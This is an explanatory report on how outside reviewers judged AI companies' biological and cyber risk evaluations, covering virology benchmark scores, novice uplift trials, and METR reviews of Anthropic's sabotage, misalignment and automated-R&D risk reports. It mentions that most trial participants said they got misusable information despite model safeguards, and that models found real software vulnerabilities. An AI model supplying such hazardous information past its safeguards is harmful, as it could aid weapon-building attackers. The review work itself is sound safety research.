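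OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. That score and the virologists' average come from different sets of questions, so SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. o3 did better than 94% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked in the 81st percentile and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 75th. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran the questions without images ten times and found that o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

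Google had run an earlier version of this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but readers could not tell from the model card that the model would outperform most specialists on the finished version. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the human baseline on a version of the test. But Anthropic's threshold required consistent expert-level performance in every subfield of virology, which no individual expert is likely to achieve.

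SecureBio suggests that models do so well because the correct answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and models have learned the views of many specialists from papers and online forums. An individual expert often misses that consensus. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and SecureBio began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

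### From a high score to a dangerous model

A high score on the virology test does not prove that a model is dangerous. The test covers only standard techniques that scientists use every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio left out the material it judged too hazardous. Asking such detailed questions also takes a fair amount of virology knowledge, though SecureBio answers that manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner get that far. The test measures advice, and SecureBio had not yet found out whether a model's advice improves results in a real lab. It asked some of the virologists whether a model this good would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains, but none were using one in their work.

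Many of the companies' own biology tests have a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were sets of questions that a computer can grade. It also found that models quickly reach the top of the scale on such tests, and that it is unclear what this implies about the real danger.

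In hacking, too, the tests differed greatly from real-world work. Despite the perfect score, Glazunov and Brand thought that models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work. Every program in their tests contained a flaw, and it was always clear how to deliver input to the program. In a large, real system, much of the work is finding where to look. This fits Stein-Perlman's view that Meta's model was not dangerous.

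The gap soon narrowed. By November 2024, Project Zero had developed Naptime into a system called Big Sleep. Willison noted in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that the system, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, early enough for the developers to fix it before release. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, later built more realistic tests. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* reports that the company's system found real bugs, including three previously unknown vulnerabilities.

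## How other reviewers judged the same claims

Most outsiders who reviewed the companies' biology tests agreed with Stein-Perlman that the published results were not enough to determine whether the models were dangerous. They disagreed about how worried to be, and two February 2026 trials with novices gave some support to each side.

### Reviews of the published reports

Luca Righetti, who later worked at the research group GovAI, made much the same complaint about OpenAI in October 2024, eight months before Stein-Perlman's essay. OpenAI had concluded that its newly released reasoning model, o1-preview, could not meaningfully help novices create chemical or biological weapons, because doing so takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI was still developing a laboratory test of this claim, and in the meantime relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions.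 Righetti argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that these questions would support the conclusion only if answering them was clearly easier than helping a novice create such weapons and the model clearly failed them.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing laboratory protocols | 81% | About 79%, using Google |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% (near-final version) | OpenAI gave no figure |
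| DNA cloning problems | 39.4% (near-final version) | 60%, using specialist software |

Only the cloning test showed a clear gap between the model and the experts. Righetti thought the model might have done better with the experts' software, or with a novice to break each problem into steps. He acknowledged that when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such software, it saw "no clear effect" on the cloning test. He couldn't tell whether the model was above OpenAI's threshold, and he doubted that OpenAI could either.

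OpenAI filled some of these gaps the following April, when its report on o3 gave experts' scores on the tacit knowledge questions. An expert at the 80th percentile got 63%. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had already outscored most experts when OpenAI cleared it. But OpenAI still did not say what score would count as dangerous, so Stein-Perlman could repeat the most important part of Righetti's criticism.

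In June 2025, Epoch AI compared eight companies' biology tests and examined what the tests implied about the real danger. It considered SecureBio's virology test more informative than the other common public ones. In LAB-Bench's protocol questions, for example, a model must spot errors that the test's designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

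Epoch AI agreed with Stein-Perlman that the companies explained too little, but it doubted the evidence of danger as much as he doubted the evidence of safety. It argued that a low score on these tests is a good sign that a model is safe, while a high score is highly ambiguous. The tests therefore neither gave strong evidence that models could help amateurs build biological weapons nor ruled it out. Because of that uncertainty, Epoch AI thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4. The same reasoning seems to apply to OpenAI's models from that spring, which OpenAI had cleared. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how o4-mini would do in Anthropic's trial with human participants.

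Righetti later helped write a standard for such reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological question sets, including the number of questions, human scores, and the results that would overturn the company's conclusion. The team consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers only reporting, so a company could satisfy every item with poor tests.

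In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them rated every item separately, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finishing.

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by at least one company. No company met the other seven, which included fully describing its elicitation and saying what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Both omissions were among Stein-Perlman's main complaints. Each company did much worse on any single test. OpenAI met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its protocol questions, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google met at most 5 of 19.

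Reed and colleagues also showed how much a missing detail can matter. They compared Google's six results with human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. OpenAI had reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on virology when asked to choose a single correct answer, which looked like no progress. In a harder format that SecureBio later recommended, where a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

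The comparison left out trials with people and probing by experts, so Anthropic got no credit for its most direct evidence. Righetti contributed to both the 2024 critique and the 2025 comparison, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers would be.

No company appears to have publicly answered Stein-Perlman's audit. California's SB 53, as enacted, requires the largest developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give regulators a full model report and to publish a summary when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

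### Estimates of the danger

An AI safety researcher writing on LessWrong in 2025 guessed that o3, with good elicitation, had perhaps a 35% chance of being above OpenAI's threshold for helping amateurs make such weapons. The researcher thought Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 might plausibly be above their companies' thresholds too. All three models beat expert virologists on SecureBio's test, and no public test ruled out the danger. Anthropic's trial came closest to doing so, but the company had disclosed little about how it chose the threshold or whether it had trained participants to use the model well.

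The researcher was not an expert in biology, and the 35% is a personal judgment that nobody can check. Even if the figure is accurate, OpenAI's conclusion was probably true. The complaint was that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its framework would have required if the conclusion was false, and that a 35% chance of being wrong was far too high to justify doing so.

The researcher wanted companies to state their uncertainty, preferably as a number, and to hire outside experts with no conflict of interest to examine the tests and publish their own conclusions. If a company thought releasing a model was worth the expected deaths, it should say so and explain why. One commenter could not imagine a company's lawyers approving such a statement. Another objection was that announcing a model's abilities might encourage people to try them. Someone suggested in reply that companies,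 given their conflict of interest, should at least report to an outside party and let it decide what to make public.

Companies would not need auditors if they published much more about their tests, but the researcher understood that they feared spreading hazardous information. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues proposed that a company show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the model report.

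Epoch AI accepted that some secrecy was probably justified, but pointed out that companies also left out harmless facts. For example, Anthropic's danger threshold of 5× seems unreachable, but it could make sense if scores in the company's planning trial could exceed 100%. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, though doing so seems unlikely to help a terrorist.

A commenter on the researcher's post cited a forecasting study that seemed to support the worry, though the commenter had read only its summary. In the study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) judged that the risk of a human-caused epidemic was substantially higher given models' current results on the virology test. Such forecasts are useful for deciding how cautious to be, but they are based on the same test scores that Epoch AI found ambiguous, so they can't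 show that a model with a high score would really help an attacker.

A LessWrong reader defended high thresholds because they thought matching human scores on the tests mostly didn't show that a model could match humans at real work, since the tests demand so little memory and learning. For example, a model might write a small decoding program in one sitting but struggle to fix a bug in a large project that its regular engineers know well. On this view, companies were right to set thresholds far above human scores, and weak elicitation mattered less.

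The reader thought the thresholds defensible if current tests are "basically worthless as capability markers". This is a reasonable explanation of why a high score need not alarm anyone, but it doesn't help the companies much, because they would then need other evidence that their models are safe, and in 2025 most of them published very little.

### Trials with novices

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to run a trial with people. Epoch AI had recommended trials in a physical laboratory because written tests could not answer two objections from sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons. The sceptics argued that much laboratory skill comes only from practice, and that an attacker also needs equipment that is expensive and hard to get unnoticed. Epoch AI was not fully convinced by either objection, because expert virologists did not seem to treat manual skill as the main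 obstacle and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

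Even the low end of that interval is a big effect, but a ratio doesn't measure how well the novices did. If the internet group got 5% of the answers right, 4.16 times that score is about 21%, but if the group got 20% right, it is about 83%. Because a ratio depends on the control group's score, this one can't be compared directly with the multiples of 1.70 and 2.53 that Anthropic reported for its own trial, which used a different task and control group.

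Language models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore missing much of what the models could offer, and people with more practice might have gained more. The elicitation problem affects trials with human participants too, so they can understate what a model makes possible.

Zhang's team also found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. That is discouraging for companies whose safety case had come to depend on safeguards. But the figure is self-reported, and much of this kind of information has ordinary scientific uses, so a model that supplied it did not necessarily fail to block what its developer most wanted to block.

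The benefit was smaller and less consistent in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind, in which novices carried out complex biological tasks by hand. The models dated from about the same time as those Stein-Perlman had audited. Participants with access to them needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. But the researchers concluded that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments.

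One possible reason is that experts write the questions in tests such as LAB-Bench and SecureBio's virology test, using technical terms a novice might not know. A novice may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong or incomplete, or not know what to ask next. The researchers suggested this could explain why trained scientists had gained more from AI in other studies. They also thought future trials could give participants more training in using the models.

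The laboratory result is the best available support for what the companies concluded in spring 2025. OpenAI had been saying since o1-preview that hands-on skill was the obstacle, and it seems to have been at least partly right about novices of that period. The result doesn't make the reports themselves any better supported, since the companies published them months before anyone had it.

It also does not prove that the models were safe. Epoch AI had warned that laboratory trials can overstate how much a model helps if the task is too simple or the organizers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and can understate it because a real attacker may be more determined and have much longer to work.

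### Reviews of newer models

By 2026, Anthropic already treated several of its strongest models as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and protected them accordingly. For Claude Mythos 5.1, it asked instead whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon, and concluded that it could not.

In September 2026 a group of reviewers on LessWrong agreed that this was likely, but raised objections similar to Stein-Perlman's. They said Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They also said the company had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May.

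The reviewers also suspected weak elicitation on a task that involved modeling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the humans had received two to ten times as many resources as the model. The exact ratio depends on the price assigned to the processor, but Anthropic could have answered the objection by showing whether a larger budget raised the model's score.

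They were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of these chemical and biological risks, though it had let outsiders test a near-final version of the model for other dangers. They wanted someone independent to see the unpublished evidence and report on it, as SecureBio had done for one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports.

METR had more of this access than most reviewers. It takes no payment for its assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to their models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR worked from an unredacted version of the report and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly.

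METR (2026) was harsher that May about a different Anthropic report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development, and had cited a survey about how its models were used internally. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of what had emerged since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

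METR had also warned that Anthropic was overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

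The difference matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The estimate of 1.97 was far too uncertain to show that the real figure was below 2. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

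METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As Brinsa notes, they would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

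This was close to the kind of outside audit that Stein-Perlman had asked for in 2025, but readers could not check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic had more power over an October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), because it could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

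Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.
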